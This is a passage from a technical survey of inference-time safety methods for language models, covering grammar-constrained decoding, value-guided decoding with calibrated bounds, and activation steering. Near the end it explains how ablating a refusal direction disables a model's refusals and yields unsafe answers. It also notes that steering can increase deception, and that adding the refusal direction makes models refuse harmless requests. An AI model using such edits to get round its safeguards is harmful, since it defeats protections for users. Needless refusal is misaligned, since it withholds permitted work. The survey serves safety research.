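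Some programs still failed to compile. After the software blocked a token, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, adding legal code until it ran out of time or tokens. A length limit can also cut off the robot's command after "MOVE". *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a decoder that keeps outputs valid under any token limit large enough to allow a valid one.

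### How well the software enforces its rules

Developers usually describe JSON output with a schema, which the decoding software translates into a grammar, but that translation can fail. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six constrained-decoding systems. The table shows how often the output was valid for simple function-call schemas and for hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

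| System | Valid, function calls | Valid, hard schemas | Preparation time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 13% | None | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | Under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 39% | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | Different set-up | Different set-up |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | Not measured | Not measured |

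(The times are medians for function calls. OpenAI's system ran with a different model.)

Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it does not run the model for text that the schema forces, such as the name of the next field. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so Guidance's lead deserves some caution. Outlines did badly on hard schemas largely because it ran out of time. All these systems have changed since. *XGrammar-2* (2026), for instance, is built for agents whose output formats keep changing.

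For safety, how a system fails matters more than how often it fails. OpenAI's system rejected about nine in ten of the hard schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. A developer whose schema is rejected knows to simplify it. XGrammar reflects the opposite choice. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features, it failed to process schemas in only 3 categories but allowed invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 and allowed invalid output in one. If software silently ignores a schema's maximum speed, the developer may not find out until a robot exceeds it. Checking the finished output with an ordinary validator would catch this and takes almost no computation.

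### Masking changes the odds

Masking checks only whether a token can lead to a legal output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose the robot's model begins with STOP 40% of the time and MOVE 60% of the time, then continues with the probabilities given earlier.

| Output | Unmodified model | Masking | Model restricted to legal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.870 |
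| MOVE 2 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.078 |
| MOVE 5 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.052 |
| Anything illegal | 0.540 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from discarding the illegal outputs and dividing the probabilities of the rest by their total, 0.46. This preserves the model's ratios, so STOP remains about eleven times as likely as "MOVE 2". Under masking the two are almost equally likely, and the robot moves 60% of the time instead of 13%. MOVE and STOP are both legal first tokens, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and it blocks "8" only after the software has generated MOVE.

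Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be 00000.

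Their correction weights each token by c, the probability that the unmodified model, continuing freely from there, would produce a legal output:

q(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ∝ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) · c(x_1, …, x_i)

For the robot, c is 1 after STOP and 0.1 after MOVE. The weight for STOP is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the weight for MOVE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.87 and 0.13, as in the table. Masking amounts to rounding every c above zero up to 1.

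Computing c exactly is infeasible for long outputs because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the masking values and lowers them as it generates samples. If the first sampled MOVE command reveals that 90% of the probability after MOVE was on illegal continuations, ASAp lowers c there from 1 to 0.1. The next command then has the right odds, but the first one did not, which is a problem if the robot has already acted on it.

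With longer outputs, the algorithm can need thousands of samples. On one programming problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it had barely converged, it produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363. Later methods try to approximate the algorithm with less computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in return for a large reduction, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction.

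For commands as short as the robot's, the software can skip all of this, let the model write freely, and try again whenever the output is illegal. This gives exactly the odds in the last column and takes about 2.2 attempts on average (1 / 0.46). If several attempts fail, the software falls back to STOP.

Restoring the model's own odds may not be desirable, though. A model that gives most of its probability to speed 8 may be badly wrong about the situation, and restoring its ratios does not fix that. The correction favours stopping in this example, but it would favour moving with other numbers.

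### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Part of the cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. On classification tasks, strict formats often did no harm, and they made Gemini 1.5 Flash noticeably better at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

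Will Kurt replied that the prompts and schemas had been poor. Geng and colleagues reran three of the reasoning tasks with his prompts and found small gains from constrained decoding. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the software.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss but used roughly twice as many tokens. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format.

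One of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, did lose much of its accuracy under masking in formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to about 30%. In some responses it filled the answer field with a remark such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar allowed.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend masking with a short proof. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and let Y be a legal answer. Masking divides the probability of each of its tokens by some Z_t of at most 1, so

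P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n) ≥ P(Y)

If the rule allows the correct answer, masking therefore cannot make that answer less likely. In the robot example, no legal command became less likely than it was in the unmodified model. In the experiments, masking matched or beat free decoding under the same prompt and format. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that encoded a fact about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

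The proof is consistent with the small loss that Lee and colleagues found from masking, because their grammars also covered the reasoning, while Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in a broken format, so repairing the format through masking raised scores less. Both results support much the same practice of letting the model reason freely and having the software enforce the grammar only on the final answer. *CRANE* (2025) does this within one response by switching the grammar on and off at special markers.

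The proof also depends on the rule allowing the correct answer. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints sometimes made programs less correct, and traced this to mismatches between the rule, the programs the developer wants and the programs the model tends to write. For example, if a hospital's dose field accepted only whole tablets, an assistant would enter the wrong dose for every patient who needs half a tablet.

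### What the guarantee covers

If the rule is correct and the software implements it correctly, every completed output has the required form. This is a stronger guarantee than prompting, training or a classifier can provide, and it holds even for hostile prompts, as long as users cannot change the rule.

Exact rules do not guarantee that the output suits the situation. "MOVE 5" has the right form even when someone is standing a metre in front of the robot. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema.

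A better rule can close some of that gap. A developer can write an exact rule for any constraint that a program can check using the text and the data it has at that moment. Examples include permitted drug names, number ranges, date formats and types. The rule can also change with each request. Before the assistant answers the liver patient, the software can read her 500 mg cap from the record and block any higher number in the dose field. The robot's software can lower the top speed to 0 when a sensor detects a person nearby. The guarantee then depends on the record or the sensor, which engineers can test without the model.

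Free prose is harder to constrain, because a rule that blocks "1000 mg" still lets paraphrases through. A hospital could avoid this by having the model fill in only a few constrained fields and using a fixed template to produce the sentence the patient reads. The patient would always get a permitted dose, but would get no answer to a question the template's designers did not expect.

Constraints that depend on meaning, such as a ban on encouraging self-harm, cannot become exact rules at all and still need a learned score.

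## Decoding guided by a learned safety score

For constraints that depend on meaning, a developer can train a scorer to estimate the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the text so far. This probability is the value function, V. Guided decoding uses the estimate to adjust the next-token probabilities before sampling.

### Bayes' rule, one token at a time

Suppose a patient asks whether she can drink wine with her new painkillers. The unmodified model starts its response with "Yes" with probability 0.6, "Ask" with 0.3 and "No" with 0.1. After "Yes" it goes on to write a safe response only 20% of the time, compared with 90% after "Ask" and 95% after "No". (The numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the probability of each token among the safe responses:

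P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, safe) ∝ P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) · P(safe | x_1, …, x_i)

The products are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.095. Their sum, 0.485, is the share of the unmodified model's responses that are safe. Dividing each product by this sum gives about 0.25 for "Yes", 0.56 for "Ask" and 0.20 for "No". The correction that restored the warehouse robot's odds has the same form, with "legal" in place of "safe".

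*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) turned this formula into a practical method. It trains a small classifier on labelled texts, cutting each text off at every point and giving each opening fragment the label of the whole text. The classifier thus learns to predict the label of the finished text rather than of the text so far. In one test, the model had to write the second line of a Shakespeare couplet. The line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. In one case the rhyme was with "fear". After seven syllables the model could have produced "clear" next, but it produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

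FUDGE met all the requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the unmodified one. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9, so the text became less fluent. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time, which says more about the check than about Shakespeare.)

If the value function were exact, applying Bayes' rule at every token would produce only safe responses, in the same proportions as the unmodified model produces. Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee this, because the classifier only estimates the probability and the software considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

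Two other early methods get their scores from language models instead of a classifier. GeDi, by Ben Krause and colleagues, uses a small model that can write text with or without the attribute. It compares the two probabilities of each token and applies Bayes' rule. DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues, uses an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. It adds their difference to the main model's values z before these become probabilities:

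z′ = z + s · (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

where s sets the strength. Both methods score the whole vocabulary at once, while a classifier like FUDGE's has to read each candidate separately.

DExperts and GeDi do not seem dependable. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could write at a specified level of politeness, out of three. DExperts hit the right level 68.8% of the time, plain prompting 56.7% and GeDi 22.1%. When the target was one of three reading levels, all of them scored between 35% and 39%, little better than guessing. A simpler method, which raises the probability of tokens that are common in the wanted kind of text, reached 84.5%. But it relies on a fixed table of tokens, which cannot record that "1000" is dangerous for one patient and normal for another.

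ProSocialAlign includes a more recent scorer of this type. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the main model's probabilities by those of a second language model, which they train on preferences about five qualities, including empathy and truthfulness. The operator can set the weight of each quality. This may suit conversations with people in distress, where several safe replies are possible and some are much kinder than others.

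### Other ways to use the score

Bayes' rule has no setting for how cautious to be. Controlled decoding, which Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds one:

π_λ(x) ∝ π(x) · exp( λV(x) )

Here π(x) is the unmodified model's probability for token x, V(x) is the value of the text after adding x, and λ sets the strength of the reweighting. This method, called exponential or Gibbs reweighting, solves the RLHF objective one token at a time.

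ARGS, by Maxim Khanov and colleagues, instead picks the token with the highest sum π(x) + w·V(x) from among the most likely tokens. In the wine example with w = 1, the scores are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.05, so the response always starts with "Ask". With w below about 0.43, it always starts with "Yes". CARDS, by Bolian Li and colleagues, samples a token and accepts it with a probability that depends on its value. The value needed for a given chance of acceptance rises as the response gets longer.

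Value-filtered decoding, from Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

π_c(x) = π(x) / Z_c if V(x) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This is the masking step from decoding under exact rules, with a learned score in place of the rule.

| | Unmodified | Value | Bayes | Exponential, λ = 2 | Filter, c = 0.5 |
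|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 |
| "Ask" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a safe response | 0.49 | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

(The last row assumes that the unmodified model writes everything after the first token.)

Exponential reweighting can be just as strict. With λ = 10, the probability of "Yes" falls to about 0.1%. But the ratio of "Ask" to "No" also falls, from 3 to about 1.8, although both lead to safe responses nearly every time. The filter does not change that ratio, but it treats values of 0.51 and 0.99 alike and removes a token with a value of 0.49.

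The two rules also respond differently to errors in the value estimates. If each estimate may be off by up to 0.1, exponential reweighting with λ = 2 can move at most about 10% of the probability between tokens. The filter's output at c = 0.5 doesn't change, because no token in the example has a value near 0.5. At c = 0.85, however, an error of 0.1 could remove "Ask" and force every response to start with "No", which moves 75% of the probability. So the filter is more robust only if few values lie near its threshold.

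### Why filtering cannot make an exact score worse

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with the true value function, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe response. Under the unmodified model, the value of a text is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the text so far has a value of at least c, every token that the filter removes has a value below that average, so removing it raises the average. The proof applies this step at the last token and works backwards to the first.

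They also conclude that, at any point in a filtered response, the probability of a safe ending is at least c. An exact filter would in fact produce no unsafe responses for any c above zero. A complete response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the filter would block any token that completed an unsafe response. After the first token, it would also always have a token left to choose, because the values of the possible next tokens average at least c, so at least one of them must be c or higher.

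Nobody has an exact value function, so the safety of the real system depends on how accurate the estimate is. Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small network that reads the generating model's hidden states. The network separates safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.96 on three datasets. Its outputs are much less accurate as probabilities, differing from the observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the position in the response.

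### Limiting needless changes

Every method in this family sometimes changes a response that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues call this an unnecessary intervention and bound how often it happens.

Their argument follows the odds that a response will turn out unsafe, relative to those odds at the start:

S_t = [ (1 − V_t) / V_t ] · [ p / (1 − p) ]

V_t is the value after t tokens, and p is the value before the first one. Among responses that turn out safe, S_t starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. Such a process is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality says that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten.

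The value falls below c exactly when S_t rises above a certain level. Putting that level into Ville's inequality gives, for one prompt,

P( V_t ever falls below c | the response is safe ) ≤ [ c / (1 − c) ] · [ (1 − p) / p ]

If the unmodified model answers a question safely 99% of the time, a filter at c = 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of its safe responses. At 90%, the limit is 11%. The model answers the wine question safely only 48.5% of the time, which puts the limit above 100%, so it is useless. The filter disturbs at least a quarter of the safe responses to that question, because that share begins with "Yes".

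The proof fails when V_t is learned, because S_t is a martingale only if V_t is the true probability of a safe ending. An estimate that is too low on medical vocabulary, for example, would fall below c in many safe responses, and Ville's inequality would not limit how many.

Conformal risk control repairs this with data. The developer

1. collects responses from the unmodified model and keeps the safe ones,
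2. records the lowest estimated value that each one reaches,
3. chooses α, the share of safe responses that the filter may disturb, and
4. sets c as high as possible while at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the n recorded values fall below it.

The brackets mean rounding down, and subtracting one allows for the next response being a bad case. For one dataset, about 860 of the 1,000 calibration responses were safe. With α = 0.05, up to 42 of them may fall below the threshold. The probability that the filter disturbs a new safe response is then at most 5%, however poor the value estimates are. Poor estimates lower the threshold, which weakens the filter.

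The guarantee requires new prompts and responses to be statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. A hospital that calibrates the filter on daytime questions can't rely on the 5% guarantee for questions sent at night. The 5% is also an average, and most of the errors could occur on nurses' questions about lethal doses.

This bound limits needless changes but not unsafe responses. A filter with c = 0 satisfies it for every α, even though it does nothing. A safety case for the hospital's assistant would need a bound on unsafe responses.

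### How the filter performed

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) on prompts from three public safety datasets, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each point on their main comparison curves is an average over 500 prompts. ARGS, CARDS and controlled decoding used the same value estimates, so the comparison is between decoding rules rather than scorers.

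The filter's responses stayed closest to the unmodified model's. It left many responses unchanged, while the other methods changed every one. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed α, as the theory predicts. At a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the alternatives and sometimes more helpful, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF.

How much safety it added depended on how many needless changes the operator allowed.

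| α | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | HH-RLHF responses where every candidate failed at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.84 | 0.86 | |
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.865 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.900 | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.950 | 68% |

The standard errors for harmlessness are around 0.02, so at α = 0.05 the filter made no measurable difference. To raise harmlessness from 0.84 to 0.935 on HH-RLHF, the operator had to let the filter disturb up to 45% of safe responses. The new response may be just as good, but in three of the published examples a safe response became unsafe after the filter intervened.

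A second test added random noise to the value estimates, up to twice their normal variation within a response.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Filter: no noise | Filter: most noise | Controlled decoding: no noise | Controlled decoding: most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

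The filter was ahead in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. On HH-RLHF without noise, the gap between 0.935 and 0.905 is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is too large for that. However, controlled decoding ran with λ = 0.2, the mildest setting in the main comparison, which can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to match a condition in their theory, but the result is weak evidence about which method is safer at full strength. Noise may also make the filter reject more tokens, because one random dip below the threshold is enough, so part of its apparent robustness could come from intervening more often.

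A bigger concern is that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the value network's training responses and judged whether the filtered responses were harmless. The network therefore learned to predict this judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. The judge agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 responses, so its error rate is about as large as the improvement on HH-RLHF. This problem affects all the guided methods alike, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than comparisons with the unmodified model. The same model also scored helpfulness, and its instructions counted a safe alternative to a harmful request as unhelpful, which accounts for some of the measured conflict between safety and helpfulness.

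### Bounds on unsafe responses

Other methods do try to bound unsafe output, and each needs assumptions that are harder to meet.

The most ambitious method is InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability one". A cost model gives each token a safety cost of zero or more, and each response has a fixed budget for the total. A response that exhausts the budget counts as infinitely bad, so any decoding method with even a tiny chance of producing one has an infinite average cost. A method with a finite average cost is therefore safe with probability one. Since no cost is negative, later harmless sentences cannot make up for an earlier dangerous one.

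The proof assumes that the cost model defines what is safe, that a method with finite cost exists, and that the software has found the best one. In practice, the software can only approximate the best method by generating several short continuations, scoring them with a small network and keeping the most promising. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, as did all responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues have not yet analysed whether the guarantee holds against jailbreaks.

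Conformal policy control takes a different starting point, a system that is already safe enough. (A policy here is a model's set of probabilities for its possible responses.) Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far a new policy may depart from the safe one:

π_β(y | x) ∝ min( π_new(y | x), β · π_safe(y | x) )

Suppose a hospital's old assistant gives a dangerous answer to some question 1% of the time, and a more helpful new one does so 20% of the time. With β = 2, the formula caps the probability of a dangerous answer at 0.02 and leaves the probability of a safe one at 0.8. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of a dangerous answer is about 2.4%. To choose β, the software weights each of the old assistant's logged responses by how much more likely it is under the combined policy than under the old assistant. It then picks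 the largest β for which the weighted average loss, plus an allowance for an unseen worst case, stays within the risk limit α.

The average loss after deployment is then at most α plus a small term that depends on how much β would change if the developer replaced one calibration example. This assumes that the old policy meets the limit, that the developer can compute how likely each response is under both policies, and that the mix of prompts stays the same. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the software approximates them, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation. Prinster and colleagues also point out that the guarantee is an average over users, so the liver patient can infer little from it about her own answer. The language model in their main test had 14 million parameters and designed artificial sequences, so the method's value for chat is still unknown.

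Limiting the distance from a safe model is enough only if the limit is very tight. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), designed to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, limits the KL divergence from a safe model at each token and proves that these limits add up to a bound on the whole text. If the total limit is 1, an error that the safe model makes in one out of 1,000 responses could occur in about 22% of responses. A medical assistant would need a much tighter limit, and would then write almost exactly like the safe model.

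A calibration set can also bound the rate of unsafe output directly. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs a guardrail classifier after each claim (roughly a sentence), deletes the claim if the classifier flags it, and samples another. To calculate the bound, they run this system on n calibration prompts, average the classifier's risk scores and add a margin for chance. If every score is zero, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, the rule of three again. In their tests on adversarial prompts, every certified setting stayed below the 10% risk limit.

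The bound covers risk as the guardrail scores it, so it excludes any kind of harm the guardrail misses. Kang and colleagues also claim that resampling preserves the model's odds among the safe responses. That looks wrong, because replacing one claim at a time distorts the odds in the same way as masking one token at a time. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the sampling distribution itself to keep the average loss from false claims below a chosen limit.

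All these calibrated bounds depend on new data resembling the calibration data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) took systems that withhold uncertain answers, calibrated them on one dataset and used them on another. They missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases where the model's ordinary error rate was above it. The tasks, such as extracting names and answering factual questions, did not involve avoiding harm, but nothing suggests that safety scores would transfer better.

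Kotte also gives a lower limit on how often such a system must stay silent. If the model's error rate is μ and the target is α, a system that can only withhold answers must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. If the assistant gives a wrong dose 20% of the time and the hospital wants 1%, even a perfect checker has to block 19% of its answers. Guided decoding can do better in principle, because it changes what the model writes. It doesn't escape the problem completely, since sometimes no available continuation is safe.

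### Speed, access and running out of candidates

FUDGE needs only the model's next-token probabilities and a classifier that divides text into the same tokens. A developer can therefore swap in a larger model of the same family without retraining the classifier. Value-filtered decoding also needs the model's hidden states. A hospital that rents a closed model may not have access to either the probabilities or the hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that providers release their own value classifiers.

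The extra time that guided decoding takes depends mostly on how many candidates the software scores. To score a token with a network that reads hidden states, the software has to run the main model on the text with that token added. If it accepts the token, it needs that computation for the next step anyway. Value-filtered decoding therefore samples one token first and draws 39 more only if the filter rejects it. The value network has about 0.5% as many parameters as a seven-billion-parameter model, so a token accepted on the first try adds almost no time. Generation slows down when the filter rejects tokens often and the batch of candidates is large.

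In Kang and colleagues' tests, resampling single claims took about seven seconds per prompt, or under five when the software stored its earlier computations. Generating ten whole responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds, and the output had a higher risk score.

The software also needs a rule for when every candidate fails. Value-filtered decoding uses the candidate with the highest value, even though it is below the threshold. This is rare at moderate settings, but at α = 0.85 it happened in 68% of HH-RLHF responses. When generation gets stuck, C-SafeGen perturbs the model's stored computations to produce more varied text. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the latest tokens in a buffer so that the software can delete an unsafe passage before the user sees it. The model then writes a critique of its attempt and tries again with the critique in its context.

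None of these fallbacks guarantees a safe continuation. For a hospital, it would be better to stop generating, discard the buffered text and show a fixed message with a pharmacist's phone number. The hospital should also leave the numerical dose to an exact rule, because a scorer trained on general judgments of harm is unlikely to rate "500" above "1000" for the liver patient.

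## Steering hidden states with learned directions

Guided decoding chooses among a model's candidate tokens. Latent steering acts earlier, by changing the hidden states from which the model computes those candidates. If it works, the model produces better candidates, and the software has fewer to reject.

### Traits as directions

Steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a trait of a text as a direction in its latent space. If caution has such a direction, a hidden state that lies further along it belongs to a more cautious text. Moving a hidden state in that direction should then make the text the model generates next more cautious.

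*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another feature or model. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes could tell black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

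Theory is of limited help to developers who steer hidden states. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that learning to predict the next token produces linear representations. But such proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, and steering usually acts in the middle ones. They also report that researchers found linear representations of relations that are common in text, such as country and capital, but not of rare ones, such as company and chief executive. A dose cap for one patient is even rarer, so a model may not represent it linearly.

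### Finding a direction and adding it

The standard recipe starts with two sets of texts that differ in the trait, such as cautious and careless answers to the same medical questions. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the means:

r = (mean state for cautious texts) − (mean state for careless texts)

While the model writes, the software replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

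h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the text away from the trait.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first rising with caution and the second with formality. If the cautious examples average (3, 2) and the careless ones (1, 1), the difference r is (2, 1). With α = 0.5, adding αr changes a state of (1, 1) to (2, 1.5), so the answer becomes more cautious but also more formal, because the cautious examples happened to be more formal. Using examples matched for formality would fix this, unless the model uses overlapping directions for the two traits.

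The developer has to choose the examples, the layer and the strength. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for an honesty direction by writing 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differed only in a closing instruction, which kept other differences out of r. They then tried the layers of Llama 3.3 70B one by one, and honesty peaked around layer 26 of 80. For the strength, they scaled the vector so that α = 1 moves a state by the distance between the two groups' means. Without such scaling, an α that has a mild effect in one model can be ruinous in another.

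### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes a trait's direction from the hidden state instead of adding to it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The dot product h · r̂ measures how far the hidden state h extends along the direction r̂. The formula subtracts that much of r̂ from h, so the result has no component along r̂.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal. They used chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far less and produced unsafe answers. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The first result shows that relying on a model's trained refusals is risky, because a person who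 can edit the hidden states can switch them off.

Ablation has no strength setting, and it can move the hidden state into a range the model has never used. For example, ordinary texts might have components between 5 and 8 along r̂, but ablation sets them all to 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so describing refusal as a single direction is too simple. The directions have a large shared component, and removing it suppressed refusals across all the categories. Steering along the different directions produced similar refusal rates but differently worded refusals.

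### From gradients to averages

Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri et al., 2020) computes a new change to the model's hidden states for every token. A small attribute classifier scores the text, and its gradient gives the direction that would raise the score. The method shifts the hidden states in that direction, then samples the next token. This fits each change to the current text, but calculating gradients at every token is slow.

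In 2023 researchers began to compute a vector once and reuse it. Inference-time intervention, from Kenneth Li and colleagues, fits probes to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It then shifts only the heads whose probes best separate true statements from false ones. Activation addition, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, takes the difference between the hidden states for one pair of contrasting prompts. Contrastive activation addition, from Nina Rimsky and colleagues, computes the r of the standard recipe by averaging this difference over many pairs, so that quirks of wording tend to cancel out.

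### Stronger is not always better

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied the method to 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, using 200 examples per behaviour, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. As strength increased, trait expression typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A likely reason is that a large added vector αr outweighs the original state, so the later layers receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

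Whether steering beat a plain instruction depended on the kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering, trait score out of 100 | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply facts. Steering made some behaviours worse, including playing a doctor.

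Output quality was much lower with steering than with prompting. Average relevance was 44 out of 100 against about 80, and average coherence was 49 against 88. These averages cover all trials, probably including steering strengths far beyond the peak, so a well-tuned system should lose less quality. The scores for misaligned behaviour measure how well steering can *increase* deception or hallucination, whereas a hospital wants to reduce them. Earlier research that Bas and Novak cite found that models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other.

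Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the two sets of examples lie and how well steering works. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait expression was −0.045. This suggests that developers can't reduce testing by using separation to predict which directions will work.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. They divided the separation by the spread within each set:

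SNR = ‖r‖² / (total variance of set 1 + total variance of set 2)

A large gap between the means of the two sets matters little if the examples within each set are widely scattered. In an artificial dataset with a known true direction, the ratio of this gap to the scatter closely tracked how well the learned direction r recovered the true one. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way.

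These results do not directly contradict the null result. Bas and Novak did not scale their measure by the spread, and their paper describes it as a gap between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. They also graded written answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steering shifted the model's preference between two multiple-choice options. A high ratio is probably a useful sign that r points the right way, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the steered text.

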